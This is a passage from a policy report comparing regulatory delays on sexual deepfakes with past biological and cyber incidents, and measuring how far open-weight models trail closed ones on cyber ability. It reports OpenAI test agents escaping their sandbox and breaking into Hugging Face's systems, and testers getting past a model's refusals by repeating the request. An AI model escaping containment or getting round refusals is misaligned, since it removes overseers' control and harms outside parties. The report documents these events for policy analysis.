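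X imposed both restrictions before the EU and the Information Commissioner's Office opened their cases, so neither case can have caused the restrictions. Public anger, and perhaps the expectation of penalties, probably had more influence. This limits what we can learn from the episode about enforcement, but it shows how quickly a company can act when it runs the model itself. xAI could see every request, and one change to its servers applied to everyone who used Grok on X.

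Running the model centrally also made the harm much larger while it lasted. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found about 590 sexual deepfakes a day on 4chan, compared with about 270,000 sexualised images a day in the Grok estimate. The true ratio is unclear because the 4chan figure covers a single board and only explicit images. Still, a tool built into a popular social network can clearly produce far more images than a specialist forum.

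### Models that people run at home

X's restrictions did nothing to stop people who run an image model on their own computers. On 4chan, users read a guide, download the software, make the pictures and post them through anonymous file hosts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concludes that restrictions on platforms and payments have little effect on this activity because it involves no commercial site or payment.

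The 4chan data cover 27 January to 8 March 2026, all after X's restrictions. Versions of Stable Diffusion made more than two-fifths of the images, and Wan, another open-weight model, made about two-thirds of the videos. These shares are approximate because they depend on a commercial detector that guesses which model produced a file. By early 2026, Stable Diffusion had been out of its developer's control for more than three years.

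Officials can still put pressure on the websites where people exchange add-ons for these models, which are small files that teach a general image model to draw a particular person. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 such files for real people since late 2022, most of them on a few public marketplaces. Marketplaces can delete these files, which would make them harder for newcomers to find. Deleting them would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes the add-ons as difficult to remove from the internet for good.

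Running a model at home still has practical limits, since making video with one version of Wan takes 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers lack. On 4chan, a small group makes most of the material, and its most active member made 780 items, about 3 per cent of the total. Police could reduce the supply on that board by identifying a few people. But posters are anonymous, and the active members teach others how to make the images, so any reduction might not last.

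The commercial sites benefit from open weights too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that nudification tools typically run on general models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. An operator who loses a domain, host or payment account still has the model and can build a new service around it. Grok's users had no copy of its image model to fall back on, because xAI never gave them one. Some may have moved to other tools, but nobody has measured how many.

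### Is the abuse falling?

The available evidence does not show an overall decline. The two signs of one in 2026, fewer requests to Grok and the disappearance of openly advertised apps from store searches, each cover only one part of the market. The closure of the celebrity site MrDeepFakes in May 2025 was also progress, but it removed a place to share videos and left the tools in use.

The traffic figures are not reliable evidence of a rise. Graphika's 2023 figure was 24 million visitors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* gives almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025, and the institute's 2026 study gives more than 40 million monthly visitors to 181 sites. But the 2026 study searched much more widely and included image editors and face-swap sites that people also use for innocent purposes. Its total counts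 a person once for every site they visit. It is also a modelled estimate from Similarweb, which had no data for 21 of the 181 sites.

The institute's ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, while Indicator recorded about 10 million a month for its own ten. Most of this fivefold gap probably comes from differences in which sites each group chose to include. Revenue figures also depend on what is included. The Tech Transparency Project put the lifetime revenue of the apps in its April study at $122 million, while Sherman, who campaigns against such apps, cites a later figure of $3.9 billion for Apple and Google that includes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot.

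Following the same sites over time is safer. Traffic to Indicator's ten sites was almost level in the six months to October 2025, but one of the best-known nudification sites received 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The US criminal ban had been in force for five months by then. These numbers do not prove that the ban failed, because traffic might have grown faster without it.

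Surveys of victims would be better evidence than traffic, but there are few to compare. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports a survey of 557 American teenagers, led by Chad Steel of George Mason University, in which more than half said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image, of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. A single survey cannot show whether these very high figures are rising or falling. Steel doubts that removals by app stores and social networks will do much, since many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or directly on the web.

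The EU ban offers a better test than any earlier law, because it targets the tools and started on a known date in 27 countries at once. The institute's ten busiest sites were all available in the EU before the ban began. Researchers could record visits from EU countries to a fixed list of sites, repeat the count a year later and compare the change with that in countries without a ban. Some users would hide their location, and the count would miss everyone who runs a model on their own computer. Even so, researchers could use the comparison to date the end of the enforcement delay for at least one rule.

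## How fast governments acted after biological and cyber incidents

In October 2001, 22 days after doctors diagnosed the first victim of the anthrax letters, the United States made it a crime to possess biological agents without a peaceful purpose. In June 2006 a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by post. Almost 18 years passed before the US government told buyers to use suppliers that screen their orders, and it told only buyers with federal funding. The United States took seven years to act on sexual deepfakes, which is between the two. If someone used a released model in an attack and governments responded as quickly as they did to the letters, the deepfake delay would be a poor guide to how long they would take.

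### One case as a forecast

A reference class is a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. The method is based on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for large construction projects. To estimate the cost of a tram line, for example, a city first looks at how far earlier tram lines went over budget, then adjusts for the details of its own plan. People who start from the details tend to be too optimistic.

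Nobody appears to have published a forecast that uses the deepfake delay in this way for biological or cyber harms. One reason for caution is that a single case says very little. If a new lag and k past lags all come from the same distribution, the chance that the new one is the longest is

P = 1 / (k + 1)

If the 89-month lag before the Take It Down Act is the only past case considered, the probability that the next lag will be longer is one half.

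The deepfake case is also not a random draw, because people cite it as an example of slow government, and this could make a forecast based on it too long. If it were the slowest of nine cases that someone might have picked, a new case would have a one in ten chance of taking longer. Harms that still have no law are easy to leave out because their delays haven't ended, and omitting them makes a forecast too short. The delay for deepfakes alone ranges from 19 to 108 months, depending on the end points chosen.

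More cases help with the first problem and partly with the others. The table gives the number of months from each event to the first new rule that bound anyone, and from the event to a fuller rule. It excludes voluntary codes. The figures are accurate to within a month, and two of the fuller rules have start dates in the future.

| Event | Where | First binding response | Lag | Fuller response | Lag |
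|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | US | Wider computer crime offence, September 1994 | 70 | | |
| Tokyo sarin attack, March 1995 | Japan | Ban on making or keeping sarin, April 1995 | 1 | Surveillance of groups behind mass murder, December 1999 | 57 |
| Plague bacteria bought by post, May 1995 | US | Rules on transfers of pathogens, April 1997 | 23 | Rules on possession, February 2003 | 93 |
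| Anthrax letters, October 2001 | US | Possession offence, October 2001 | Under 1 | Rules on possession, February 2003 | 16 |
| Smallpox DNA bought by post, June 2006 | US | Condition on federal funding, April 2024 | 214 | Stricter condition in full force, October 2027 | 256 |
| Mirai botnet, October 2016 | UK | Security duties for device makers, April 2024 | 90 | | |
| Mirai botnet, October 2016 | EU | Security rules for wireless devices, August 2025 | 106 | Cyber Resilience Act in full, December 2027 | 134 |
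| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | US | Directive to pipeline operators, May 2021 | Under 1 | General duty to report incidents, not in force in November 2026 | At least 66 |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | US | None by 1 December 2026 | More than 4 | | |

### Sarin and anthrax

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Japan had no law against making or keeping sarin at the time, but it had one 32 days later. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but this case is included with the biological ones because the cult had also tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

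The one-month lag is counted from the Tokyo attack, but Aum had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. Counted from Matsumoto, the lag is ten months. For most of that time the authorities did not know what kind of crime they were dealing with, and the police spent months suspecting a local man whose wife had been poisoned.

Japan was much slower to control the group itself. In 1997 a commission refused to dissolve Aum under an older law on subversive organisations, and Japan did not pass a law letting officials keep such groups under surveillance until December 1999.

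The United States responded to the Tokyo attack with hearings and, in September 1996, a law that funded emergency-service training in cities. Its first binding controls on pathogens were prompted more by a domestic case. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist links, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Possessing plague was not an offence, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In April 1996 Congress ordered rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens, which took effect a year later. A laboratory that already held such a pathogen and never shipped it still did not have to report it.

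The anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, led to new laws in the United States. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October, made it an offence to possess certain biological agents. A further law in June 2002 led to rules that made laboratories register the most dangerous agents and submit to checks. The rules took effect in February 2003.

The 22 days make Congress look somewhat faster than it was. The attacks of 11 September had already set the bill in motion, and the government had sent its draft before the first anthrax diagnosis, so the letters only added urgency. The 16 months to the laboratory rules are a fairer measure of the letters' effect, and are still short by the standards of this table.

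Congress acted without knowing who was responsible. The FBI first pursued the wrong scientist and did not name its final suspect, the Army researcher Bruce Ivins, until August 2008. The attack was clearly deliberate, though, because the envelopes held threatening notes along with the powder.

### Twenty years of screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous requests by comparing the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and looking into who the customer is. If something matches, a human expert reviews the order, and the company may ask what it is for or refuse it.

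*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about mail-order DNA to 2002, when researchers at Stony Brook used it to make infectious poliovirus from the virus's published sequence. Before then, anyone who wanted the virus needed a sample of it. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order.

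In December 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. This was early action, because synthesising the virus was then very difficult. But the law also covered any virus with more than 85 per cent of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA makers feared that an innocent order could expose them to a serious charge. A federal advisory board recommended repeal two years later, and the case shows the risk of defining a preventive crime in a few lines.

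For the Guardian's test in June 2006, a reporter invented a company, gave the address of a London house and bought 78 of the roughly 185,000 units that make up the smallpox genome. He had taken scientific advice to make sure the fragment was harmless. The Guardian reported that many suppliers did not screen orders, or did so only some of the time.

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity told the government to develop and mandate common screening standards and to tie federal research money to suppliers that met them. The attention delay was about six months, compared with the five or six years Congress took over deepfakes.

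Almost all the time after that was lawmaking delay. An interagency group met in 2007 and preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easy to update and needed no new regulator. The health department published a draft in November 2009 and the final text in October 2010, 52 months after the newspaper's order. This was the world's first national screening guidance, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

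The government made no concerted effort to revise the guidance until 2018, and the meetings it held that year did not lead to a formal review. Officials tried again in August 2020 and finished the revision in 2023. On 29 April 2024 the White House went further and made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. Just over a year later a new president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

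The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in that order, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. It is much stricter than the old policy. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, and a benchtop machine that prints DNA must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A whole institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years if one of its researchers breaks the rules. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

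The screening requirement still binds only people who take federal money, so a private laboratory that takes none can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Two bipartisan bills would cover everyone, but neither has passed. By November 2026, the lag had reached 245 months, and there was still no duty on all sellers to screen.

Industry resistance does not explain the delay. Seven DNA companies formed a consortium in the summer of 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress for a mandatory law. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the letter, which the foundation helped to organise.

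The difficulty was partly technical. In 2006 scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous genetic sequence, and in 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. The government used its existing lists of controlled pathogens instead, so the problem mainly delayed a good rule. Presidents also acted through executive policy, which their successors could undo.

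The absence of an attack probably mattered more. No one is known to have hurt anybody with mail-order DNA, and the voluntary system worked tolerably well. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found compliance "pervasive", though *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that smaller suppliers were still inconsistent in 2024. An official in 2015 could reasonably have put the subject aside, but a person with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not check.

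Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022, and they attribute the increase to the pandemic, fears about AI and unusual support from industry. Their 18 include letters, strategies and bills, so the count reflects government interest more than binding law. Other governments have not done much better. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, a New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetic modification, and the EU expects to adopt a binding act in 2027. American gridlock can therefore explain only part of the delay.

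### Worms, cameras and a pipeline

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that became the first large attack on the internet. It copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the model for the emergency teams that most countries now have.

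That team had no power over anyone. Prosecutors did not need a new law to charge Morris, because Congress had made unauthorised access to certain computers a crime in 1986. A jury convicted him in January 1990. Congress widened the offence in 1994 to better cover people who recklessly spread damaging code. Nobody required software companies to fix the flaws that the worm had used.

Of the cases in the table, Mirai in 2016 is the closest to open-weight models, because its creators published their tool. Mirai was a program that searched the internet for cameras, recorders and routers, tried about 60 common factory passwords on each, and took over any device where one worked. Its operator could then order the network of captured devices, a botnet, to flood a target with traffic. At the end of September 2016 one of the creators posted the code on a hackers' forum. Three weeks later a botnet based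 on it attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and many other services became unreachable for part of a day.

The three people who wrote the code pleaded guilty in December 2017, but this did little to stop others from copying and altering it. The lasting remedy was to make the devices harder to hijack, which required governments to regulate manufacturers.

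Britain tried a voluntary code in 2018, passed an act in December 2022 and brought it into force in April 2024. The act bars makers of connected products from shipping them all with the same default password, and requires them to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will provide updates. Britain's lag was 90 months, one month longer than the American lag on the publication of sexual deepfakes. California had a weaker law in force after 39 months. The EU's first binding rules for such devices took effect after 106 months, and the main duties of its Cyber Resilience Act will apply after 134.

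The Colonial Pipeline attack drew the fastest government response of the cyber incidents. On 7 May 2021 criminals locked the company's computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and drivers queued at petrol stations. Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. It could do so because it had held authority over pipeline security for almost 20 years, though it had previously relied on voluntary guidelines.

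Congress passed a general duty to report cyber incidents in March 2022, ten months after the attack, and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the detailed rule. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover some 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. They would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed the statutory deadline for the final rule and then promised it by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It missed that date too.

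*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the CIRCIA rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that it will take effect early in 2027. Of the 66 months to November 2026, 56 came after Congress passed the law. SC Media also links the law to SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that came to light in December 2020. Counted from then, the lag had reached 71 months by November 2026.

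### What the fast responses had in common

Judging by these cases, governments seem to act quickly after a visible attack, as with sarin, anthrax and the pipeline, and slowly on prevention when nothing has happened, as with DNA screening.

The Morris worm and Mirai were both front-page news, but the rules that followed took between 39 and 134 months. The absence of deaths does not by itself explain the delay, because nobody died in the Colonial Pipeline attack either, and rules came faster after it.

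The kind of response seems to matter at least as much as the visibility of the attack. Banning an act that almost nobody defends, such as keeping sarin, is easy. Duties on suppliers are slow, because officials must decide which firms to cover and what counts as compliance. The table holds seven lags for first duties of this kind on suppliers or operators, if we count the registration of laboratories after the anthrax letters and treat the general reporting rule as taking effect in February 2027. In months they are

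1, 16, 23, 69, 90, 106, 214

and the middle value is just under six years. The American duty on platforms to remove deepfakes took 101 months, longer than five of the seven. That makes the deepfake delay slow but not freakish.

These seven cases are a small, hand-picked set. Two follow from the same botnet, and all began with events that people still remember. A list that included forgotten incidents would probably contain more cases that led to no rule.

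Existing legal power helps to explain why the pipeline order was an outlier at one month. The order needed no new statute and applied to a limited number of known companies. The laboratory rules built on a system for pathogen transfers that was already four years old. Officials took years when they had to create both the legal power and the list of firms.

In June 2026, the US administration acted quickly on AI models even though no attack had occurred. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Old powers let officials act within days, but a measure that rests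 on a stretched reading of those powers may not last. The order also worked only because Anthropic ran the models itself, as xAI did with Grok.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most recent case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible and that it had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation.

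Congress reacted the same day, when Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, a Democratic congressman pushed to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader safety bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A bill to set security standards for AI agents followed in early September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

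Some of these texts existed before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors had released on 4 June, more than a month earlier. As with the Taylor Swift images, the scandal helped bills that were already under way.

On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring their models during training and use, keeping an internal team that checks the monitoring, hiring outside auditors, and having an independent board committee act on the auditors' findings. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*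 (2026) points out, and it does not bind companies that did not sign.

By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into several AI companies for possible violations of consumer protection law, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on recent security incidents. Baker Botts links this investigation to the recent series of security breaches, the most prominent of which was at Hugging Face.

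More voluntary measures followed. On 4 October the President announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for developers on handling incidents during the training and testing of agents, including limits on the tools and networks that agents can reach. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both measures.

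No binding federal rule appears to have followed by the start of December. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January, in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets will lapse, as several deepfake bills did.

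California came closest to a binding response. On 9 September its governor signed two acts that set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. But both bills dated from 2025, and neither orders a company to contain its agents. The only measures that stopped anything came from OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and then decided against releasing its newest one.

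The episode is only a limited guide to how governments would respond to the misuse of released models. OpenAI owned and controlled the agents, and could switch them off. It is an American company, and it identified itself within five days of the first public report. Investigators could not expect such help from someone who attacked a hospital with a downloaded model. The government still had no binding rule after four and a half months, even though the case was easy in these respects. The case was also a poor test because nobody died and the public suffered nothing like a fuel shortage. A deadlier incident might well have led the Senate to act.

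### Reasons to expect a faster response

The strongest reason to expect faster action is that the attention delay would be short. Lawmakers took years to treat sexual deepfakes seriously, partly because they discounted the harm. Few people would discount the harm from a pathogen or from a cyberattack that disables a hospital's computers. The newspaper's DNA order led to an official report in six months, and the break-in at Hugging Face led to a bill five days after it was disclosed.

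Governments would also have laws in place already, since making a biological weapon and breaking into a computer system are serious crimes almost everywhere. Prosecutors could charge an attacker at once, whereas victims of deepfakes often had to wait for a legislature to outlaw what had been done to them.

Permanent agencies also already exist to handle biological and cyber incidents. When the US health department drafted its DNA guidance in 2009, it could tell companies to report suspicious orders to the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI office. The women in the first deepfake videos had no comparable office to report to.

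These advantages mostly speed up the search for the attacker, and may do less to speed up rules for the developers whose models attackers use. Existing criminal laws can even delay such rules, because officials can argue that current law is sufficient. The Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, and both the President and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission have stressed that they will enforce the laws already in place.

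Even a bill written for catastrophic risks sets a high bar for government action. In October Anthropic circulated a draft that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. Critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company said it would reconsider the thresholds. Such a court order could stop a release, but it would achieve much less after the weights were public.

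### Reasons to expect a slower one

Officials have to recognize a biological attack before they can respond to it, and an attack can look like an ordinary outbreak. In 1984, in the largest biological attack in American history, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials did not think the outbreak was deliberate. The truth came out about a year later, when the commune's leader accused his followers. The scientists who had investigated waited until 1997 to publish because they feared that others would copy the method. No federal rule followed directly from the attack.

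Companies can keep cyber incidents quiet too. The rule that would require them to report incidents to CISA was still under review in November, more than five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Sexual deepfakes, by contrast, were public, and anyone could open the site and count the videos.

An AI model's role in an attack would also be harder to prove than its role in a deepfake. A fake nude is itself proof that someone used an image tool, but a pathogen carries no sign that its maker consulted a language model, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with the developer. Investigators might catch the attacker and still be unable to show that the model made any difference. Legislators who wanted to restrict the release of models would then lack clear evidence that the release had contributed to the attack, and developers could fairly ask for it.

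Many of the relevant companies are also abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers. It adds that Chinese AI relies more on open models, which makes safeguards inside the model harder to enforce. An American rule would not reach a model that a Chinese laboratory had published, or a supplier that sells only outside the United States.

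Foreign firms do sometimes cooperate. Large Chinese DNA companies, including BGI, have joined the international screening consortium and attest that they check orders. Mehta and Hopkins expect access to the American market to push others to do the same. That incentive is weaker for an AI developer that gives its model away than for a company that wants to sell DNA to American laboratories.

Rivalry also makes governments reluctant to bind their own companies. When the accord came out, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Ten days earlier, President Trump had promised that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. This obstacle was smaller for deepfakes, because no government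 thought it needed a strong nudification industry to keep up with China.

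## What the same delay would cost if released models aided biological or cyber attacks

Stable Diffusion, with its open weights, came out four months after the closed DALL-E 2. Recent measurements put the best open-weight language models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The American deepfake delay of 89 months is 13 to 22 times as long as that gap. If a government took that long to deal with a dangerous language model, the public would be exposed to it for years. The harm would depend on how likely an attack is in each of those years. Nobody knows that, but a small calculation shows which unknowns matter most.

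### How far open models trail

The open-weight gap is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at four months on average for January to late May 2026. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date when the model then leading was not clearly better.

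The size of the gap depends on the definition of "clearly better". The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That test is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher.

Epoch gives two reasons why even its figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any index can show.

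For hacking, the most detailed figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the most advanced models. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as closed models released in February.

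The seven-month figure comes from a harder test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap was longer than seven months, because it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its day. AISI treats the network test as the weaker evidence because it covers fewer cases.

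AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had overtaken GLM-5.2 among open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average,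 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to do so, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The open models were therefore about three months behind in first completing the attack, but further behind in reliability, since the best closed models finished it in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker may care more about whether a model can succeed at all than about how reliably it does. Ten independent attempts, each with a one in ten chance, give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. However, the network in this test had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

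The newest figure, from October 2026, is a gap of 6-7 months. Barry reports it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had become the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

| Source | Models compared | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | Open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
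| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table shows no clear trend. AISI's gap narrowed and Epoch's general gap widened by a month, but each organisation uses its own tests, and a single strong release on either side can move a figure by months. Other tests make the gap look smaller. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated companies, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent. The difference was wider on the harder of the two networks, where the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

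Closed models have since moved ahead again. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a much better protected simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run, where an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human team was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, one standard Windows protection was disabled, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

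OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. An American law that took 89 months from September 2026 would arrive in February 2034. The 2027 date is shaky, because AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap could not be used to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models had made since April.

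### What is known about biology

No one has published a comparable gap for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The best evidence on whether language models help people in a laboratory is a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026. It found no significant difference on its main outcome between novices with and without a model's help.

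That is a good reason to doubt claims that chatbots can already enable beginners to make pathogens. But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect if few beginners succeed. Suppose, for example, that a model doubled beginners' success rate from one in ten to one in five. With about 76 people in each group, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about four times in ten.

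The trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since reached that level. Kimi K2.6, released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's general index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, a difference well within the margin of error. If general ability is a fair guide to usefulness in a laboratory, the trial is mildly reassuring about the open models of spring 2026. It provides little evidence about models released since then, or about how much a model might help a trained biologist.

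Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Because the model is closed, Anthropic can monitor and withdraw it. The developer of an open model of equal ability could do neither after release, and might not have run the same tests.

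Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to perform malicious tasks to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that, under this standard, each release can be harmless compared with the last one while the general level of danger keeps rising. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

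The open-weight gap could be longer for biology than for cyber if developers keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite several studies where this filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous biology, and one where a filter did not work on gpt-oss. They are less hopeful about filtering out hacking knowledge, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. A developer who wants a model to fix software well cannot easily leave out knowledge of how to break it.

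### The adaptation buffer

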